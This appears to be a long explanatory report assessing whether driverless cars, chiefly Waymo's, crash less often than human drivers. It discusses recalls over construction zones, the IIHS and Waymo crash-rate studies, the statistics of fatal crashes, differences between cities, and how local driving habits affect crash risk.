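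The industry can reply that the study assumes a car nobody means to build, since developers can program an ADS to obey speed limits and avoid illegal manoeuvres. Speeding played a part in 23 per cent of the crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15 per cent. If the cars prevented all of those as well, and no crash involved both, the total prevented would rise from 33 per cent to 71 per cent. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes "a third" as a forecast. But Mueller and colleagues were describing what happens if designers copy human habits, and the industry is in effect promising not to copy them.

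The promise is hard to keep in full, though, because a driver can be within the speed limit and still be going too fast. In Britain in 2024, police who used the older list of factors recorded "too fast for conditions" in 16 per cent of collisions and "exceeding speed limit" in 7 per cent. Police who used the newer list recorded them in 17 and 14 per cent. An ADS can obey every sign and still have many of these crashes unless its designers make it slow down for rain, darkness and parked vans. Waymo's more assertive driving style and the Speed Offset in Tesla's driver assistance both make driving less cautious.

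Companies can also point to measured crash rates, and Waymo publishes rates well below those of human drivers. Measurements on real streets are better evidence than any classification of past crashes. But a lower rate for one company's cars wouldn't show that another company had made the same choices.

### Errors that people seldom make

How much safer driving would become without human error also depends on the errors that machines add. Aviation has decades of experience with such errors. The National Academies' *Driverless Motor Vehicles Not Yet Ready for Prime Time* lists automation failures and situations that designers did not anticipate among aviation's problems, even though the sky is a simpler environment than a street.

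In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it. Pulling over after a collision is normally a good idea, but the software did not detect that a person was under the car. An ordinary driver who had just hit someone would very probably stay put and get out to look, though some human drivers have dragged people too. A British police officer could record human error for this crash because a person's driving started it. The crash would then count towards a figure like the 88 per cent, even though the software caused the dragging.

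Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. Impatient or inattentive people do this too, but it is unusual for a sober, attentive driver to do it repeatedly without realising that anything is wrong.

The best documented case is Waymo's recall over construction zones. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that it was the company's second recall in just over a month. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April. Five more cars did much the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into an area with active construction. The Next Web's *Waymo issues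 its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* quotes a passenger who said the car "sped up" with construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the software's priorities were wrong, a car could detect every cone correctly and still drive between them, so better sensors would not help.

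### One fault in thousands of cars

Seven cars made this mistake on one day because they all ran the same software. Suppose a thousand people drive up to a confusing lane closure, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it. About ten will drive in. Then suppose a thousand identical driverless cars arrive, and there is a 1 per cent chance that their software can't handle this layout. Probably none will drive in, but if the software has the fault, all of them will. The expected number is ten in both cases, but the software's mistakes would all happen together instead of being spread over many closures, as human mistakes are.

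Real cars behave less uniformly than this, because each one approaches the cones at a different angle and in different traffic. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled cars had the defect, but its report describes only 13 incidents. A shared fault can therefore go unnoticed in every car until circumstances trigger it, and then appear in several cars at once.

The same uniformity makes the fault easier to fix. After the May incidents, Waymo kept its cars off freeways. No authority could do the same overnight with every human driver who might misread a traffic cone. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driving without a human had it. The update improved the detection of construction zones, changed their priority relative to other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. When a human driver learns from a mistake like this,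 mostly only her own driving improves. The British call for evidence describes learning across a fleet as one of the greatest opportunities of automated vehicles.

However, an update can only correct a fault that engineers have understood. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving after the April incidents, until it improved how its cars recognised and responded to freeway closures. A month later, the seven cars drove between the cones in the Bay Area.

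New software can also introduce a new fault to the whole fleet. If the revised detector mistook ordinary roadside cones for a construction zone, every car with the update might slow down on an open freeway with fast traffic behind it. A company can reduce this danger by trying an update in a few cars first, but meanwhile the rest of the fleet has to stay off the freeway or keep driving with the old fault.

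## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers on the city streets where researchers have compared the two. Outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of other companies' cars, mainly because those companies don't publish how far their cars drive. Thirteen incidents in construction zones can expose a fault in the software, but they can't show how often the cars crash overall. To compare the cars with human drivers, researchers have to count crashes and miles for both and make sure the two counts measure the same thing.

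### Making the counts match

The human figures have to come from the same places and years as the driverless ones, because crash rates vary a lot from one area to another. They also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a company counts every crash that any of its cars is in. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. The human rate is therefore 1.9 per million miles if you count crashes and 3.3 if you count vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

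Crashes are harder to match by severity because the reporting rules differ. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving an ADS, and until June 2025 it covered almost any contact, however slight. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, mention a report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a set amount, often $1,000.

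Counting only the crashes that ended with a tow can overstate how often driverless cars crash badly. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every company that reports to NHTSA, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes after which only the ADS car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. Damage is a poor explanation for the difference, since the ADS car is disproportionately the one standing still when another vehicle hits it. Companies call a tow truck whenever a car can't keep driving itself, and a minor knock to a sensor may be enough.

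Human drivers also leave around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Self-driving companies report nearly all of theirs. Researchers can correct for this difference by scaling up the human crash rate. If 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, police records include only 68 of every 100, so researchers divide the recorded rate by 0.68. They can instead exclude the company's minor crashes that a human driver would not have reported.

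### The Insurance Institute's count

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, a research group funded by insurers, removed the minor crashes. They started with 1,692 reports filed under NHTSA's order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many described the same event, which left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then dropped those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or involved a human driving the car, along with two that lacked a usable description, leaving 736.

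For each of these, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, together 22 per cent of the 736.

Waymo was the only company with usable mileage figures. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years. The researchers left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

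| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower (60% to 94% lower) |
| Ran into the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
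| Another car ran into it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

The intervals show how far chance alone could plausibly have moved each result. The overall reduction is far too large to be due to chance. The figure for cyclists comes from three crashes, so we can learn almost nothing from it.

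The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged a reasonable person would report. If they had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes among the 736, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83 per cent higher than the human rate. If they had counted only the 25 they were sure about, it would have been 0.5, 88 per cent lower than the human rate.

To match the human rate, though, Waymo would have needed 203 reportable crashes in 50 million miles, more than three times as many as the researchers found. They checked their judgement against signs of police involvement in NHTSA's data, which appeared in 68 per cent of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42 per cent of the "maybes" and 16 per cent of the rest. They take this to suggest that, if anything, they counted too many. That is doubtful, because the same percentages imply police involvement in about 180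 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. Some officers may have come only because an empty car was blocking the road. But if the percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of those crashes, still less than half of 203.

The study is a preprint that IIHS has submitted to a journal. It isn't fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage. Two of its three authors had also worked with Waymo's researchers to write a checklist for such comparisons. But IIHS has no obvious reason to favor the company, and it criticizes the quality of the data at length in the paper.

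### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. It publishes its own comparison with human drivers and updates it as new crash reports come out. These are the rates per million miles for crashes on ordinary streets, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
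|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's injury rates, for both its own cars and human drivers, are more than twice those in the IIHS study. Waymo includes every reported injury, while IIHS left out, for example, people who complained of pain but went on their way. Waymo also divides the human rate by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Despite these differences, the two methods give injury crash rates 81 and 82 per cent lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

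The correction for unreported crashes comes from a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city. Even without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so it probably understates the human rates for those.

The rounded figures imply that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but a rough calculation that treats the human rate as exact still gives a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. The same calculation gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent for injury crashes of any kind, of which Waymo had about 182.

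Waymo's researchers have had the method peer-reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, as Jang notes. The current figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404. An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found an injury crash rate 80 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's advantage has therefore persisted while its service grew nearly fortyfold.

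These are still a company's studies of its own product. Reviewers can check a method but rarely collect the data again. Outsiders can check much of Waymo's work, though, because the company publishes its mileage, its human benchmarks and the identification number of every crash report it used.

Insurance claims are another source of evidence, and they don't depend on anyone calling the police. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to study liability claims, in which someone else demands that the insured party pay. These claims come closer than crash counts to measuring who was responsible. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A larger study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims.

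The larger study also compared Waymo with people driving cars built between 2018 and 2021, which have better safety features than the average car. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles explain very little of Waymo's lead. Waymo says all these differences are statistically significant, but it lists the larger study as under peer review.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

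A fleet can drive a very long way without killing anyone and still not have shown that it is safer than people. Suppose human drivers cause r deaths per mile, and an ADS is exactly as dangerous. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is:

chance of no deaths = e^(−r × n)

We can be 95 per cent confident that an automated driving system is safer than human drivers if its fleet drives so far without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. The distance required is 3.0 divided by the human death rate per mile. If that rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

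A record with no fatal crashes can mean little over a shorter distance, as the IIHS figures show. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving any company's Level 4 cars in NHTSA's data from July 2021 to December 2024. The human drivers in their comparison were in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (A rate of deaths would be lower, partly because two cars in the same fatal crash count twice here.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

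Waymo has driven much further since then, but it reports fatal crashes only as part of its total for crashes with a serious injury or death, and says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths alone. Judging by its rounded figures, it has had at most about three fatal crashes, not counting any for which it hasn't yet obtained the police report. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six over the same distance. If Waymo had none or one, that would be fairly good evidence of fewer deaths, but three could easily be luck. The comparison may also be too favorable to Waymo, because its cars have driven mostly on slower streets, where people probably have fewer fatal crashes per mile.

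Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would avoid many of the fatal mistakes people make. It can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because a sample of human crashes doesn't contain any. For now, the main evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths is that their crashes cause so few serious injuries.

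### Being in a crash and causing one

The rates above count every vehicle in a crash equally, whether or not it was at fault. If a lorry runs into a car waiting at a red light, both count. That suits the outcome reading of "safe", but the fault reading also requires knowing who caused each crash.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were stopped before 28 of their 64 driverless crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 crashes and might have been in another 5. That comes to 0.2 crashes per million miles, which isn't comparable to the human rate of 4.06 because the human rate includes many crashes where someone else ran into the human driver.

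Rear-end crashes allow a fairer comparison. Each involves one driver who hits and one who is hit, so the two numbers are equal among human drivers as a whole. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, Jang found that the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit (95 per cent interval 5 to 23).

If the cars braked so abruptly that people kept running into them, Jang's ratio would fall without anyone being safer. Jang acknowledges that the method can't rule this out by itself. But according to the IIHS rates per mile, other cars run into the back of Waymo's about 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars. The interval only just includes no difference, so the reduction may be partly chance, but nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often than human-driven ones.

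A more awkward problem with the evidence on who hit whom is that the companies write the crash descriptions in NHTSA's data. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with separate records of where the car was damaged. According to those records, the ADS car did the hitting in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only 7. Jang therefore used the damage records for the rear-end ratio. Teoh and colleagues had three people read the descriptions to decide which car had hit the other. People may be harder to mislead than a language model, but the study's figure of 91 per cent for running into the car in front could still make the ADS cars look somewhat better than they are.

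### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes in the IIHS study that a reasonable person might have reported, nearly all in 2023. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate because they had no usable mileage for Cruise. NHTSA requires companies to report their crashes but not their miles. Over a hypothetical 50 million miles, Cruise's crash rate would have been lower than Waymo's, but over 5 million it would have been twice the human rate.

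California regulators did collect some mileage, which *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used to compare crash rates in San Francisco. The data covered about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo. The paper found that test cars with a human safety driver on board crashed about as often as ordinary drivers. But its rates ranged from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles across groups, well above the 4.06 in the IIHS study, presumably because it included minor bumps. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had only about three reportable crashes over Cruise's distance, too few for a firm conclusion about how dangerous Cruise's cars were.

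Researchers can study the kinds of crashes a company's cars have even without knowing their mileage. Jang compared the mix of crash types in police records with the mix for driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes, between about a fifth and just over half of the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share, between a quarter and a half of the human share.

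A small share of crashes doesn't imply a low crash rate. Suppose a company's cars have 10 crashes while turning and 90 of other kinds. If the other crashes doubled, turning crashes would fall from 10 per cent of the total to about 5, even though the cars were no better at turning and were crashing nearly twice as often. Waymo also accounted for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in Jang's main comparison, so the results are weak evidence about other companies. When Jang left Waymo out of the rear-end analysis, the remaining cars still rear-ended others far less often than they were rear-ended, at a ratio of 14 to 100, but the uncertainty interval for the 14 ran from 0 to 45.

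Zoox, an American robotaxi company, had 10 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, most or all of them with a human supervising. The study doesn't name Tesla's robotaxis. A list of their crashes would not show whether they are safer than human drivers without the distance they had driven and how much of it was with a human supervisor in the car. Crash figures for Tesla's FSD can't substitute for robotaxi data, because FSD is driver assistance.

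Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving. This seems a modest request, since the companies must already have these figures. Until a company publishes them, neither its supporters nor its critics can show whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo's record can't be used to judge other companies' cars.

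### Objections to the Waymo comparison

Even the IIHS study depends on crash reports that Waymo wrote, which is a fair criticism. Waymo replies that the law requires the reports and that NHTSA can investigate a company that leaves something out. NHTSA used that power against Cruise, which had to accept a consent order after it failed to report fully on the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The case shows that a company may leave out important facts, but also that a serious omission can be discovered. For Waymo's true crash rate to match the human rate, it would have had to hide 139 additional crashes, which would be much harder than playing down one.

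A better objection is that driverless cars are often empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries.

Empty cars clearly affect the injury figures, but they don't come close to accounting for the whole reduction. Of the 33 crashes with someone in the Waymo, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. If the same share of all 64 crashes had done so, Waymo's rate for such crashes would still have been about two-thirds lower than the human one. Waymo adds that its cars' airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. Empty cars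 also can't affect the 68 per cent reduction in all reportable crashes, which includes those that only damaged property.

IIHS and Waymo also use the average driver as the benchmark, which is easier to beat than the careful and competent driver. Waymo defends this as the right way to measure its effect on today's streets. In the invented town, a fleet that crashed 68 per cent less often than the average driver would have 0.64 crashes per million miles, slightly fewer than the careful driver's 0.8. Whether real careful drivers are that much better than average is an open question.

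Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. Most of the miles are recent, so old versions have little effect on the total, but a dangerous new update could take a while to show up. If an update doubled the injury crash rate for 5 million miles before anyone noticed, it would add only three or four crashes to the 182. Waymo says it tests each new version separately before release, and that dividing the miles into smaller periods would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are reasonable, but the published rate is still evidence about Waymo's driving over several years, not about its latest software.

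Waymo's crash rate describes its cars as they actually operate, with remote staff available to help when the software has trouble with a situation. Some people therefore doubt that the record should be credited to the software, but this makes little difference to someone crossing the street. The reliance on staff would matter if Waymo expanded faster than it hired and the help became slower.

Finally, extra traffic could cancel out a lower crash rate, as it did in the invented town. With an injury crash rate 82 per cent below the human one, 100 Waymo miles lead to as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. Injury crashes fall if those 100 miles replace more than 18 miles that people would otherwise have driven. If most of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the train, and the cars drive empty between trips, crashes could rise even if Waymo barely changed the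 city's total traffic. Waymo therefore isn't quite right that its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80 per cent before they caused more crashes. It considers such an increase unrealistic. A taxi service probably replaces a good deal of human driving, much of it by other taxis, so a fall seems more likely, but we can't confirm it from the crash rate alone.

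## Why does the answer change with place, conditions and definition?

The 68 per cent reduction in Waymo's crash rate is an average over four cities, and in one of them its cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues give these rates of police-reportable crashes per million miles, leaving out freeways:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans (95% interval) |
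|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower (66% to 84% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower (37% to 89% lower) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower (4% to 58% lower) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher (87% lower to 3.7 times as high) |

The intervals come from a rough calculation that treats the human rates as exact. They show how little the Austin result means. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 crashes over the distance Waymo drove there, and Waymo had two. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48 per cent lower than theirs, and with one more, 55 per cent higher. (The paper itself puts the Austin figure at 3 per cent higher and IIHS, in its press release, at 4. The difference is only rounding.)

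Averages over several cities can mislead when Waymo and human drivers drive in different places. Waymo drove 32 per cent of its miles in San Francisco, while the human comparison group drove 12 per cent there. But weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove only changes the overall reduction from 68 to 67 per cent.

### San Francisco's low human crash rate

Most of the difference between the Phoenix and San Francisco comparisons comes from the human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was about 40 per cent higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, which could be chance, but the human rate was only about half the rate in Phoenix. If people in San Francisco had crashed as often as people in Phoenix, Waymo's rate in San Francisco would have been 66 per cent lower than the human rate.

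San Francisco's drivers may be less safe than their crash records suggest. Their rate of injury crashes was 1.27 per million miles, close to Phoenix's 1.33, but injury crashes made up 53 per cent of recorded human crashes in San Francisco and 29 per cent in Phoenix. Either San Franciscans have unusually few minor crashes, or many never reach police records. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) also raises the possibility that the city's result reflects inconsistent police reporting. Arizona requires people to report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California, which probably adds minor crashes to Phoenix's total.

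The differences between cities mostly disappear if we count only injury crashes. Waymo's rate was 81 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix (based on seven Waymo crashes), 78 per cent lower in Los Angeles (two crashes) and 75 per cent lower in San Francisco (five crashes). With so few crashes, the real reductions could differ between cities by much more than this, but these figures are no evidence that the cars drive badly in San Francisco.

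The mileage figures are another weak point. Between 2023 and 2024, the official estimate of human driving rose by 29 per cent around San Francisco and fell by 18 per cent around Phoenix, although the number of crashes hardly changed in either place. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the states report it. If San Franciscans drove as far in 2024 as in 2023, Waymo's crash rate there in 2024 was 46 per cent lower than theirs, rather than the 31 per cent calculated from the official estimate.

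The human figures also include Oakland and other places around San Francisco, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city. If people crash more per mile on the city's crowded streets, as seems likely, the comparison understates how well Waymo did relative to human drivers.

### Darkness and slow streets

Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 41 per cent happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The cars might detect objects less well at night, or they might do more of their driving then, as taxis often do. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by time of day for either group, so they warn against treating these percentages as a measure of risk.

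If people and Waymo both drive 25 per cent of their miles in the dark, Waymo's crash rate is 52 per cent lower than people's in the dark and 74 per cent lower in daylight, so its advantage is smaller in the dark. If Waymo instead drives 40 per cent of its miles in the dark, its crash rate is 70 per cent lower in the dark and 67 per cent lower in daylight, so its advantage is almost the same in both.

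For every million miles driven, day and night combined, Waymo had 0.52 crashes in the dark and human drivers had 1.09. Waymo's crash rate in the dark could be higher than theirs only if the share of its miles driven in the dark was less than half the human share, which would be surprising for a taxi service.

Waymo's crashes also happened on slower streets. Nearly half were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, where human drivers had 8 per cent of their crashes (though another 24 per cent of the human crashes had no recorded speed limit). None of Waymo's were on roads with a limit above 45 mph, compared with 20 per cent of the human ones.

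The simplest explanation is that Waymo's cars spend most of their time on slow streets. This probably lowers Waymo's injury figures, since slower crashes hurt people less. The effect on the total number of crashes is harder to guess, because slow city streets have more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians per mile. To separate driving skill from the choice of streets, researchers would need human crash rates for each speed limit, but the federal mileage data are grouped by road function, not speed limit.

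*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a fair comparison has to match the roads, the conditions and the car's operating limits as well as count miles. Teoh and colleagues couldn't match the time of day or the speed limit.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

In an earlier study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding matched individual crashes instead. They paired each of 548 crashes of ADS cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars on the same type of road, at the same place or a similar one within 5 miles, and at a similar time and day of the week. They then looked for features more common in one group than in the other.

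The odds that a crash happened in rain were about a third as high for ADS crashes as for human crashes. But the odds that it happened during a turn were twice as high for ADS crashes (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 2.8), and the odds that it happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high (2.6 to 10.8). Hope (2024) reported the study under the headline *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds*.

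The headline doesn't follow from the result, because the study compared crashes with other crashes and not with miles driven. Suppose that over the same distance and in the same conditions, human drivers and an ADS have these invented numbers of crashes:

| | Dawn or dusk | Other times | Odds of dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50 | 950 | 0.053 |
| ADS | 25 | 95 | 0.263 |

Suppose an ADS has half as many crashes as human drivers at dawn and dusk and a tenth as many at other times. It is safer at every hour, but the odds that one of its crashes happened at dawn or dusk are five times the human odds. A car that really is dangerous at dusk could also produce an odds ratio of 5, and the study's method can't distinguish the two cases. Abdel-Aty and Ding write in their methods section that they compared the characteristics of crashes, and that the two groups' exposure was too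 unequal for a direct comparison. They are less careful in their abstract, where they describe ADS crashes as having "a lower chance of occurring" in most situations.

There are other reasons to doubt the dusk figure. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5 per cent of the automated cars' crashes (including those under driver assistance) and 4.9 per cent of human drivers' crashes, so the excess appears only in the matched model. That model matched crashes by time of day, so its estimate presumably depends on crashes at similar hours but in different light, perhaps because the seasons differed. Only some of the 548 crashes would then be useful for estimating the effect of dusk.

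Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light may confuse cameras, and that a car that hesitates before turning may get hit by the driver behind. Both explanations are reasonable, but they tested neither. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid objected that the statistics obscure the specific problems because they don't describe the systems involved or what went wrong in each crash. In the wider data, a person rather than the system was in control of 72 per cent of the ADS cars that ran into the back of another vehicle.

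Newer evidence doesn't support the worry about turning, at least for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of side-impact and angled crashes, many of which involve turning or crossing traffic, was 61 per cent lower than the human rate. Jang's finding that only a small share of driverless cars' crashes involved turning is consistent with this, though Jang doesn't consider the two studies' results directly comparable. The effect of dawn and dusk remains unclear because Teoh and colleagues counted both as daylight.

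### Four cities and two benchmarks

The city results can also change depending on which human driver the car is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful driver has half the crash rate of the average driver in the same city. That is a little easier to beat than the rate of the careful driver in the earlier invented town, which was 0.4 times the average.

| City | Waymo's rate (average driver = 1) | Fewer crashes than the average driver? | Fewer crashes than the careful driver (0.50)? |
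|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| Los Angeles | 0.29 | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| Austin | 1.04 | No | No |

A regulator who compared the cars with the average driver would approve them in three cities, and one who compared them with the careful driver would approve them in two.

The table doesn't account for sampling error or fault. With sampling error included, only Phoenix clearly passes the stricter test, because the interval for Los Angeles reaches 0.63. San Francisco doesn't clearly fail it, because its interval starts at 0.42. San Francisco's result also depends on which crashes we count. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate there was 0.25 of the human average, which would pass both tests if careful drivers also have half the average number of injury crashes.

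Teoh and colleagues judged that the ADS car was not the main contributor, or even possibly the main contributor, to any of the seven reportable ADS crashes in Austin, including Waymo's two. Someone who defines safety by fault would therefore call the cars safe there, even though Austin was the one city where they crashed more often than human drivers.

If "safe" means driving as a careful and competent driver would, the answer for Phoenix could change in the opposite direction. A car that enters a closed construction zone without hitting anything, as Waymo's cars did there in April 2026, adds nothing to the crash rate, but such a driver would have stayed out.

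The distribution reading concerns Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists, which was 19 per cent higher than the human rate but based on only three crashes. *Automated vehicles*, the British consultation, cites a larger Waymo study with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists. But if the 19 per cent increase had persisted over many more miles, cyclists would have been worse off even though total crashes fell by two-thirds. That transfer of risk could make the cars unsafe on this reading.

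### What other drivers expect

Crash rates also depend on how well a car fits in with local driving habits. Suppose an ADS needs 4.5 seconds to turn across the oncoming lane and clear it, and the next oncoming car is 4 seconds away, travelling at 50 km/h. In a town where drivers usually make room, the oncoming driver notices after a second and brakes gently, at about 1.1 metres per second squared, and the ADS gets across. The same turn ends in a crash or an emergency stop in a town where drivers hold their speed and expect the turning car to wait.

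Waiting too long can also lead to a crash. If the ADS waits for a gap of 7 seconds in the town where everyone accepts a gap of 4, the driver behind may assume it is about to go, look away to check the traffic, and roll into the back of it.

Both mistakes appear in some of the earliest crash reports. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, looked at twelve crashes, all at low speed near junctions. The automated car was at fault in only one, because it wrongly expected another vehicle to give way. In most of the others, the researchers thought the underlying cause was that the other driver expected the automated car to behave differently. Twelve crashes of early test cars can't show how common such misunderstandings are today. They may still occur in Phoenix, where Waymo's own researchers found that its cars were hit from behind slightly more often, according to ScienceBlog,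 though chance could also explain that.

*Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (2022) mentions two statistical models of which gaps in traffic drivers accept, one based on junctions in Nigeria and the other on video of five intersections. A developer could use such a model to predict how drivers will behave at similar junctions, but would need to check it before relying on it elsewhere.

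Drivers' habits may also change once automated vehicles arrive. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) concludes from a simulator experiment with 63 people that the proportion of automated trucks in traffic affects how closely people follow the vehicle ahead. The participants were recruited by emailing university students, and 51 of them were under 30, so other drivers might adapt differently. But if the effect is real, a company that studied local merging before launching its fleet would have to study it again afterwards.

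A car has to predict local habits, but it doesn't always have to copy them. Hojas says that drivers break traffic rules "almost constantly", including rules on speed, following distance and changing lanes. If everyone in a city follows one second behind the car in front, an ADS that does the same will surprise nobody but have very little room to stop. It can instead leave two seconds and accept that other cars will sometimes cut into the gap. The better choice is less obvious at the junction, because waiting for a longer gap protects the oncoming driver but may confuse the one behind.

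### Using evidence from somewhere else

Under the tenth of Britain's draft safety principles, vehicles should be designed to take account of "the specificities of the territory where they ...". If a company supports its safety claim by comparing the vehicle with human drivers, or by using data from them, the data must be "representative of comparable locations and circumstances". The data should also come from sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers.

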